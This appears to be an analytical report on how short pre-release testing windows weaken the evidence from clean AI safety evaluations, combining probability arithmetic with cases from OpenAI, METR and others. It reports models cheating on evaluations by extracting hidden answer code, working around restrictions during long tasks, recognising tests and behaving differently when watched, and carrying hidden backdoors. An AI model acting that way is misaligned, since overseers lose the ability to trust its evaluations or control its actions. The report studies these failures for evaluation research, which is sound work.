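The table has no row for two of the models that outsiders tested in the autumn of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2. METR's index of its evaluations lists one of Claude Opus 5.5 dated September 22, but that is the date of publication, and the index doesn't give dates of access. The blog thezvi names Sequitur Research, SecureBio, the UK institute and Irregular among the outside testers of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. Sequitur found large improvements in the model's biological abilities, while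 the model's scores on OpenAI's own high-level biology tests had slipped slightly. A reader weighing those results against each other would want to know how long Sequitur had worked and what it had tried.

An evaluator's failure to complain is also weak evidence that it had enough time. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

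### From months to days?

These records only half support the Financial Times' contrast between six months for GPT-4 and "just days" for later models. Outside evaluators have often had just days. Apollo, SecureBio and the UK institute all had about a week or less for testing, and METR had windows that short three times.

The evidence for the earlier months is thinner. According to the GPT-4 system card, as Chen quotes it, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. The card does not state how long any of them had the model. For GPT-4o, red-teaming before the launch lasted about two and a half months, but its card doesn't give individual access times. These were long projects in which many people explored a model as it developed. The later figures are mostly for single organisations running their own tests, so comparing the two exaggerates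 how much testing time fell.

EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* makes this comparison, putting the fall in testing time at more than 95%, from over six months for GPT-4 to less than a week for o3. METR had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, so "less than a week" cannot be true of every tester. The newspaper's sources may well have had only days, since OpenAI can give testers different amounts of time before the same launch. With GPT-5, for example, METR had three weeks and a team testing for hidden malicious instructions had two.

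The records show that few outside evaluators have had more than two weeks with a model before its release, and several of those with less time said they had left work unfinished or could not draw a firm conclusion. The records don't show the same evaluator going from months to days, since METR's access to OpenAI's models had recently grown from about a week to at least two when the Financial Times published its report in April 2025.

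## Why a clean result from a short test is weaker evidence

A short test that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it could have caught a serious flaw. Probability theory makes this relationship exact, if we assume for now that everyone involved is honest and that the test never reports a flaw the model doesn't have.

### From detection probability to confidence

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Before seeing the test result, the reader estimates p, the chance that the model has a serious flaw. The reader also needs the detection probability D, the chance that the test finds a serious flaw if the model has one.

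A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the model has a flaw and the test misses it, which has probability p(1 − D), or the model has no serious flaw, which has probability 1 − p. The chance of a flaw after a clean result is the share of this total that comes from missed flaws:

chance of a flaw after a clean result = p(1 − D) / (p(1 − D) + 1 − p)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, so p is 20%. A test with a detection probability of 57% catches 114 of the flawed models and misses 86. The 800 sound models also pass, which makes 886 clean results. If all we know about a model is that it passed, the chance that it has a flaw is 86 in 886, or 9.7%.

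The rule is simpler when stated in odds. Before the test, the odds of a flaw are 200 to 800, and a clean result multiplies them by 1 − D. The odds stay the same if the test could not have caught any flaw (D = 0) and fall to a tenth if it catches nine flaws in ten (D = 0.9).

### How the answer changes with working days

Evaluators with more time can usually run more tests, so D should grow with the number of working days, t. A simple curve for this is:

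D(t) = 0.9(1 − exp(−(t − 2)/8)) for t above 2

For the first two days D is zero, because the evaluators are still setting up. It then rises at a slowing rate towards a ceiling of 0.9, closing about 63% of the remaining gap every eight working days. With that ceiling, this kind of test would miss one serious flaw in ten however long it ran. Some flaws may well be that hard to find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

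All the numbers here are illustrative. Evidence on the real shape of the curve has to come from flaws found in later testing and use. The table gives results for a p of 20%, then for other values of p and the ceiling, changed one at a time.

| Working days | D, with a ceiling of 90% | Chance of a flaw after a clean result, p = 20% | The same, p = 5% | The same, p = 20% but a ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
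| 2 or fewer | 0% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 18.3% | 4.5% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 56.9% | 9.7% | 2.2% | 14.6% |
| 20 | 80.5% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 12.1% |
| No limit | 90% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 11.1% |

Clean testing from day 3 to day 10 lowers the estimated chance of a flaw by 8.6 percentage points. The next ten days lower it by 5.1 points, and all later testing lowers it by only 2.2. On this curve, extra days help an evaluator most when the original window is only slightly longer than the set-up period.

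If p is 5%, shortening the test raises the remaining risk by fewer percentage points, because there was less risk to begin with. A clean 20-day test still cuts the risk to about a fifth of its starting value, roughly as it does when p is 20%.

Lowering the ceiling to 50% weakens a clean result more. Even unlimited testing then leaves an 11.1% chance of a flaw, which is higher than the chance left after ten days with the better test. An evaluator whose methods can't reveal half of the serious flaws would gain more from new methods than from more days with the old ones, although developing new methods also takes time.

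### How to read three clean days

A clean result after three days lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe only from 20% to 18.3%. Almost all of the reader's confidence in the model must come from other evidence, such as the record of earlier models or the developer's own tests. If that evidence is good, the model may still be very likely to be safe.

A short clean test is not evidence of danger either. The multiplier 1 − D cannot exceed one, so a clean result cannot raise the chance of a flaw above p. This is easy to overlook because news of a short window often arrives after the safety finding. Someone who assumed that the evaluators had 20 days would put the chance of a flaw at 4.6%, and would have to raise it to 18.3% on learning that they had three. That increase only corrects an overestimate of what the test showed, and is no reason to go above the initial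 20%.

The reason for the short window can also be evidence, but it changes p, not D. If a developer shortened the testing because it feared the result, p should go up. If the window was short because the model differed little from one that evaluators had already studied, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, p should start lower.

### When a short test finds a danger

If false alarms never happen, a test that finds a flaw proves that the flaw exists, whether it took three days or three months. Time matters for a clean result because the evaluators may have missed a flaw that a longer test would have found. Missed flaws don't weaken a finding of danger, since they could only make the model more dangerous.

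Real tests produce false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of sound models. On the illustrative curve, with p at 20%, a reported danger is then real 73% of the time after three days of testing and 95% of the time after 20. The short test does worse because it finds few real flaws, so false alarms make up a larger share of its reports. Even so, a report of danger after three days should raise the reader's estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to 73%, whereas a clean result should lower it by less than two percentage points.

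People can also check a reported danger by reading the transcript or repeating the run. METR's staff did this with the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs that a monitor had flagged for cheating. With a clean result, there is no particular run to re-examine, so checking it means looking for flaws again, which takes time the evaluators didn't have.

Haste causes false alarms when a team skips these checks. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated attack tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. When researchers read the model's replies, they found that most were refusals quoting the harmful phrase, which had triggered the scoring program. They estimate that the scoring programs supplied with most such tools recognise about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attacks really succeed, only about 14% of the successes reported by such a program are real.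 A team with no time to read transcripts could publish the inflated number.

One failure is also weaker evidence when the question is how often a model fails rather than whether it can. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts with one that does so for 0.5%. In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Even the single harmful answer favours the safer model, because the worse model should produce about five. If both rates are ten times lower, one harmful answer in the same test provides more evidence than a clean result. The asymmetry between a failure and a clean result is strongest when a single success is enough to prove a capability, such as designing a DNA sequence that evades screening.

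### No failures in n trials

If a test consists of n independent trials and produces no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications, provided that they had treated more than 30 patients.

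The rule comes from the probability of a clean run. If each trial fails with probability f, n trials all succeed with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time.

After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. After 3,000, it could still be as high as 0.1%. If users then made a million similar requests a day, the model could fail up to 30,000 times a day in the first case and up to 1,000 in the second.

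The same formula gives the detection probability, D, for a given number of trials. For a flaw that appears once in 1,000 trials, D is about 10% after 100 trials and 95% after 3,000. An evaluator with time for only 100 trials would be about as likely to catch this flaw as the three-day tester on the illustrative curve.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) shows the effect of too few repeats. In its tests, the same prompts were put to Gemma, a small Google model, many times. The estimated failure rate was close to zero after a few samples and settled at a higher level only after a moderate number. Evaluators who are short of time tend to drop these repeats.

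Even a large test can miss a very rare failure that is almost certain to appear in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a failure is absent from a test but appears later. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, the chance that it does not occur in 3,000 trials but then occurs at least once in a million uses is about 97%.

The rule of three also leaves out what the reader knew before the test. A Bayesian can add that knowledge as a prior, a starting judgement about which failure rates are likely. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, the choice of prior matters most when there have been no failures, and priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 100 clean trials, one common neutral prior gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 102 and another gives 1 in 202.

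### When the trials are unlike real use

The rule of three depends on trials being independent, and test prompts often aren't. Test designers may write 25 versions of one request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Under a standard correction that Kaur uses, a test of 3,000 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, provides about as much evidence as 880 independent prompts. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.34%, though Kaur warns that the correction is approximate.

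When an expert adapts each question to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole session as one trial because the questions depend on each other, so a hundred such questions do not justify a limit of 3%. The session could still be strong evidence if the expert usually succeeds with dangerous models and fails with safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, if a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list aimed at a rare harm. Skilled testing can therefore make up for some missing time, but only if the testers have long enough to make a real attempt.

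A more serious problem arises when the trials are not typical of how people use the model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to intervene. They conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. The rule of three is more cautious, giving an upper limit of three failures per million miles at 95% confidence. Both conclusions could fail if human drivers began to behave more aggressively around such cars, because the test miles would no longer represent the conditions the cars face.

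The same limitation applies to Apollo's test, in which GPT-6 Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate in that exercise below 0.015%, but we could not infer from it how often Astra falsifies data in a different job.

Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts could still resemble requests from real attackers, which are the ones that matter for catastrophic misuse.

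A developer can partly make up for a shortage of trials by extrapolating. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely individual test queries are to produce a harmful response, then projects the risk across far more queries than anyone could test. This could let developers learn more from a short testing window, but the projection depends on the test queries resembling later ones, and the researchers say only that they hope this holds for many kinds of risk.

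### Absence of evidence and severe tests

A clean result is weak evidence, but it is still evidence, despite the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). His central example is fossils of forms intermediate between two species. If finding one would support the idea that the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must count against it, at least a little. How much it counts depends on how likely the search was to find one.

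The same reasoning applies to an AI test. If finding a dangerous ability would raise the chance that the model is unsafe, then looking for it and finding nothing must lower that chance. The slogan is strictly true only when D is zero, either because nobody looked or because the search could not have succeeded. Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 is close to this case.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have found the claim's flaws, had there been any. If a method had little or no chance of finding them, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test". For the claim that a model has no serious flaw, the test becomes more severe as D rises. On the illustrative curve, 20 days of testing is a fairly severe test, while three days is hardly a test at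 all.

Mayo distinguishes how well a claim has been tested from how probable it is, and the table shows why this matters. When p is 5%, a clean three-day test lowers the chance of a flaw to 4.5%. When p is 20%, a clean 20-day test lowers it to 4.6%. A reader deciding whether to use either model should be about equally confident in both, but in the three-day case nearly all of that confidence was there before the test. If the developer cites the test as its reason for calling the model safe, the reader should accept that reason in the 20-day case and largely reject it in the three-day case.

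Mayo's approach competes with the Bayesian one. Mayo (2025) responds to critics who argue that, once the data are in, a method's capacity for error should no longer affect the conclusions. That dispute matters less when a test simply finds nothing. The Bayesian calculation uses 1 − D, the chance of a clean result from a flawed model, and Mayo's severity also depends on D. Under both approaches, therefore, a clean 20-day test is stronger evidence than a clean three-day one. They differ on whether a reader should also assign a value to p.

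### The objection that nobody knows D

The most serious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the detection probability, D, of an AI safety test. To measure it directly, testers would need a collection of models with known serious flaws and a record of how often the test found them, but the flaws that matter most are those nobody has discovered yet. A critic could therefore choose a low D to make a clean result look worthless, and a developer could choose a high one to make it look conclusive.

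According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example of how indirect a test can be. Testers can't observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Any estimate of how often such a test would miss the real danger is largely guesswork.

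The objection means we can't know that a particular model has, say, a 9.7% chance of a flaw. But for any p other than 0 or 1, a higher D still means a lower chance of a flaw after a clean result. A longer test of the same model by the same people can include everything in the shorter one, so the extra days should not reduce D, though they might not raise it if the method can never reveal the flaw. D could fall if the developer changes the model during a long test and leaves the evaluators with an old checkpoint.

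Knowing that a shorter test gives weaker evidence is of limited use without some idea of how much weaker. If five extra days of testing raised D only from 10% to 12%, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would fall from 18.4% to 18.0%, and few people would delay a launch for that.

Evaluators can narrow the range by trying their test on a model that they know has the dangerous ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. Mayo similarly tests her bathroom scales by checking that each registers an extra three pounds when she holds three copies of her own one-pound book. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a high catch rate could overstate how well the test works on the model being evaluated, because that model may recognise the test and behave well when the reference model did not.

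The searchers for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, overestimated D. They listened for the aircraft's underwater beacons and heard nothing. According to *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), the wreckage lay in an area that this search had thoroughly covered, and both beacons had probably failed. A new search in 2011 started from a probability map that allowed for beacon failure and found the wreckage quickly. The analysts believe that searchers would have found it up to a year earlier if they had planned the 2010 search this way.

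*Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) explains that the silence was evidence about the beacons as well as the location, so a full calculation would also have given the probability that the beacons weren't working. Evaluators can treat an unknown D in the same way. Suppose a test is equally likely to be good, with a D of 90%, or poor, with a D of 10%, and p is 20%. A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to 11.1% and raises the chance that the test is poor from 50% to 54%. The second change is small because the flaw, unlike the missing aircraft, may not exist.

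Uncertainty about D, the chance that a test catches a flaw, matters more when several tests come back clean. If two tests each had an independent 50% chance of catching a flaw, two clean results would reduce the probability that the model has the flaw from 20% to 5.9%. If both tests rely on the same method, and that method is equally likely to be good (a 90% chance of catching the flaw) or poor (a 10% chance), the probability falls only to 9.3%.

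## What later testing and use found that early tests missed

Flaws found after an early test are the most direct evidence of what such tests miss. Testers may miss a flaw because they run out of time, never look for that kind of flaw, or have no method that could settle the question, so a late discovery doesn't always mean that they needed more time. Extra time helps most when it was the only thing they lacked.

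### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

In the best-known late discovery, testers found dangerous abilities in GPT-4 only after about two months, according to a Financial Times source. Windows Central and TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing raises safety concerns* (2025) repeat the claim but don't confirm it, because both rely on the newspaper's report. Neither names the abilities, and OpenAI's general reply about balancing speed and thoroughness doesn't address what happened with GPT-4.

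If the claim is true, a test lasting a few days would probably have missed those abilities. Detection would also have been slower than on the illustrative curve, where evaluators make more than 99% of their eventual discoveries within two months. That slower pace is plausible for a model so unfamiliar to its testers. But a shortage of time may not explain the delay. OpenAI might have supplied a more capable checkpoint in the second month, or a specialist might have joined late. Identifying the cause would require a dated log like the one METR published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

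Reporters learned more about GPT-4o, and OpenAI responded to them directly. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Fortune) that safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. The Washington Post had reported one week, though the two figures may cover slightly different work. One of Fortune's sources said the teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not move. The sources said OpenAI had chosen May 13 to get ahead of Google's conference the next day. This supports the families' claim about why OpenAI chose the date, but not their claim that Altman ordered it.

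When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its staff had not finished or verified all the safety tests, but their preliminary assessment was that the model was safe. A source said a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium". The researcher told colleagues it might be "high", a level at which the company had promised not to release a model.

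The Wall Street Journal had reported parts of this account in September 2024. Kahn and colleagues say that multiple sources independently confirmed "aspects" of the timeline, but they don't specify which, and they attribute the persuasion finding to a single source. OpenAI's reply is better confirmation of the higher ratings, because the company disputed only what they meant. It said that they came from a flaw in the method of the later tests, and that "medium" was correct.

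OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely. That is weak evidence about persuasion, because people usually don't know when a chatbot has talked them into a false belief.

Outsiders can't tell which persuasion rating was right. If the later one was, OpenAI released a model that it should have held back under its own rules. If the later tests were flawed, the original finding stands, but OpenAI learned only after the launch that two of its measurements disagreed. With more time before the launch, it could have discovered the disagreement early enough to act on it. Resolving the disagreement would also have required an agreed way to measure persuasion.

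A rushed test doesn't always miss a danger. Kahn and colleagues reported that some staff thought OpenAI's o1 model was not safe enough to release in September 2024, and that a team was still refining it after the launch, but they described no danger that emerged later. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, then members of the OpenAI board's safety committee, said that the company had tested o1 rigorously and delivered it safely. Journalists have little reason to write about longer tests that find nothing new, so the GPT-4 and GPT-4o cases show that late discoveries happen but not how often.

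### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through its checks.

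OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked with the model, and a small number of customers tried it in an A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions of a product. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not part of the launch process.

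A longer A/B test would probably have made the mistake worse, because a larger sample would have made OpenAI more confident in the model's good score. OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause the sycophancy, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied on ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it.

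The hands-on testers came closest to catching the flaw. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they didn't identify sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. His criticism is fair, but it benefits from hindsight. Testers may have had similar misgivings before launches that went well, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happened.

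OpenAI therefore missed the flaw mainly because it didn't test for sycophancy, and it then handled the one warning it did get poorly. OpenAI mentions no deadline. Extra time could have helped if staff had used it to investigate why the model felt wrong, for example by reading its replies to users who were mistaken. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality to block a launch, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers could explain what bothers them, which could reveal problems that approval ratings hide.

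Customers exposed the flaw within two days partly because so many of them used the model for so many purposes. A test team would struggle to match that variety even in months of testing.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since tried to bring some of that variety into testing before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replays real conversations with a new model. The team, all at OpenAI, takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed by software. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the team grades real conversations in the same way and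 compares the rates of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on April 20, after OpenAI had released the model. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the results could not have shaped the revised forecasts. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with, and both corrections made their method look worse.

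The table shows three of the better revised forecasts and three of the worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
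| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. A forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) suggested that this would become rare in GPT-5.4. Instead, it became about three times as common as in GPT-5.2, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the paper's forecasts were much closer, with a median error of a factor of 1.5.

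The researchers had registered a prediction that their simulation would beat the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The results did not support this. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on the overall score, where the p-value was 0.66. (A p-value is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if the simulation were no better.) The simulation did better when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases. Those changes matter most, but a developer can't know in advance where they will occur.

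Williams and colleagues also predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. Its forecasts were closer for six of nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the results. The original forecasts, the only ones made before the release, gave weaker evidence (p = 0.13).

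The simulation was better at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, it got the direction right for 12 of 13 large changes in harmful content, compared with 7 for the existing tests. Nine of those 13 changes came from earlier releases, which the researchers analysed in retrospect. When small changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the existing tests got 16.

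### How much more computation can find

With deployment simulation, a team can replay more conversations without writing new tests, so it can calculate how coverage grows with effort. A simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the rule of three, the team would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of including that failure.

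Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably spot a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for as many as ten new types, any of which the audit could miss. With about 700,000 real conversations, they could therefore claim to cover only behaviours that occur at least once in about 35,000 conversations. Ten times as many conversations would cover behaviours roughly ten times as rare. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4. The researchers say it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where that behaviour first appeared, but they worked this out in retrospect, from one fairly common behaviour.

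More computation reduces the error from a small sample, but it can't correct an unrealistic simulation. The researchers traced most of their largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, to differences between the simulation and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Whether simulation makes a short window more informative

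When testing time is short, the system probably helps to find common misbehaviour in ordinary chats. A developer only has to build it once and can then reuse it for each new model, so a team with only a few days could still examine hundreds of thousands of realistic replies. The study measured accuracy, not working days saved, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

The method would help little with a rushed biology or hacking test. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it presents simulation as an addition to hostile testing, not a replacement. Old conversations may also fail to bring out an ability that older models lacked, since users had no reason to ask for it. The main study excluded business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files, and it simulated only one reply at a time.

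The researchers made some progress with coding, where a model may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and outside services. They used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model imitate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitating model the original session, the matching code and other aids, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

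External evaluators would get less from the method because they don't have the company's private conversations. The team tested it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent company data. With WildChat, the method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider with a short testing window could use the method with public data for a rough comparison, but not for a firm conclusion.

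Simulation might have caught the sycophantic update, because graders would have judged the replies rather than whether users liked them. But someone would have had to include sycophancy among the behaviours to grade, or the audit would have had to detect it as a new behaviour. The forecast for emotional reliance, the closest category in the study, was too low by a factor of three.

Anyone who later sees the real rates can also check the forecasts. A forecast of 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies can turn out to be wrong, which makes it easier to score after release than a statement that a model is "safe enough". If a developer published forecasts for several releases, readers would have some evidence of how much its tests tend to miss, at least for common misbehaviour.

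### Tests that a model can recognise

Extra testing time is of little use if a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. To measure how easily a model can tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a fresh copy of the same model and asked which of the two each came from. The copy classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many standard tests had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

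A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while working. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that the model was considering how people were overseeing it. They found such signs in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. According to automated monitors, thoughts about testing or oversight also affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulations.

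Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, but people chatting with a model rarely give it a good opportunity to falsify data or sabotage a project. To study such behaviour, evaluators still have to invent the situation, and the invented details can show the model that it is being tested.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was limited in a different way. METR had the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning, but it still could not reliably estimate how long a task the model could handle (its time horizon), because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

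| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to complete it honestly, and excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

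More runs of the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so rewriting tasks and closing loopholes might help. That work takes time, which an evaluator would have to spend on improving the tasks rather than rerunning the old ones.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement adds little support for it. The conclusion therefore deserves about as much weight as the trend and the shared scores do.

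METR also explained why future models could be harder to judge. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and told METR about them. This reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But METR warned that if later models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have become better behaved or only learned to avoid detection. It said that traditional pre-release testing can't establish which, because that requires "deep access to internal systems".

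This warning applies to GPT-6 Astra. Its low rates of misbehaviour are consistent with both a real improvement and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test. Testing it for longer with the same access would not show which explanation is right.

### Failures during long internal use

Some failures appear only when a model works on its own for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built for such work. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get round it. Individual steps could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

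OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can interrupt it. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

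OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should release models gradually and watch them closely. The case supports gradual release, but not shorter testing beforehand. Limited internal use served as extra testing, because people were watching the model and could stop it before the public had access. But the sycophantic update reached ChatGPT's users before OpenAI recognised the problem.

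The old tests missed these failures partly because developers had designed them for models that worked for shorter periods. Another week of testing would not have helped if evaluators had spent it on more short tasks. But longer tasks also need a longer testing window. OpenAI says long-running models may work for hours, days or even weeks, and an evaluator with three days can't observe a week-long session, even by running many copies of the model at once.

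## Calendar days compared with testing effort

A developer can admit that a testing window was short and still deny that the testing was weak. It can argue that automation sped up the work, that more people shared it, or that testing had begun months before on earlier versions. It can also argue that the model had changed too little to need much testing, or that a limited release would contain any harm. Each of these defences is sometimes right, but system cards often lack the figures needed to check them.

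### Automated testing

In 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation was one reason for its faster testing. It makes the same argument in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, saying it has built automated evaluations that can keep up with its more frequent model improvements. It also promises expert-led "deep dives", though it plans to run them less often, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Automation is therefore a good answer to a complaint about the routine tests, but not to a complaint that a launch left no time for a deep dive.

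Automation saves the most time on a fixed set of tests, because a developer with enough computing power can run thousands of questions at once. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that re-running evaluations under different conditions to raise a score "can be done in a very tight timeframe", according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). They were describing a marketing practice, but safety testers could use the same speed to search for settings that bring out a dangerous ability. They also complained that OpenAI does not always explain properly in the GPT-6 Astra system card how it ran its evaluations.

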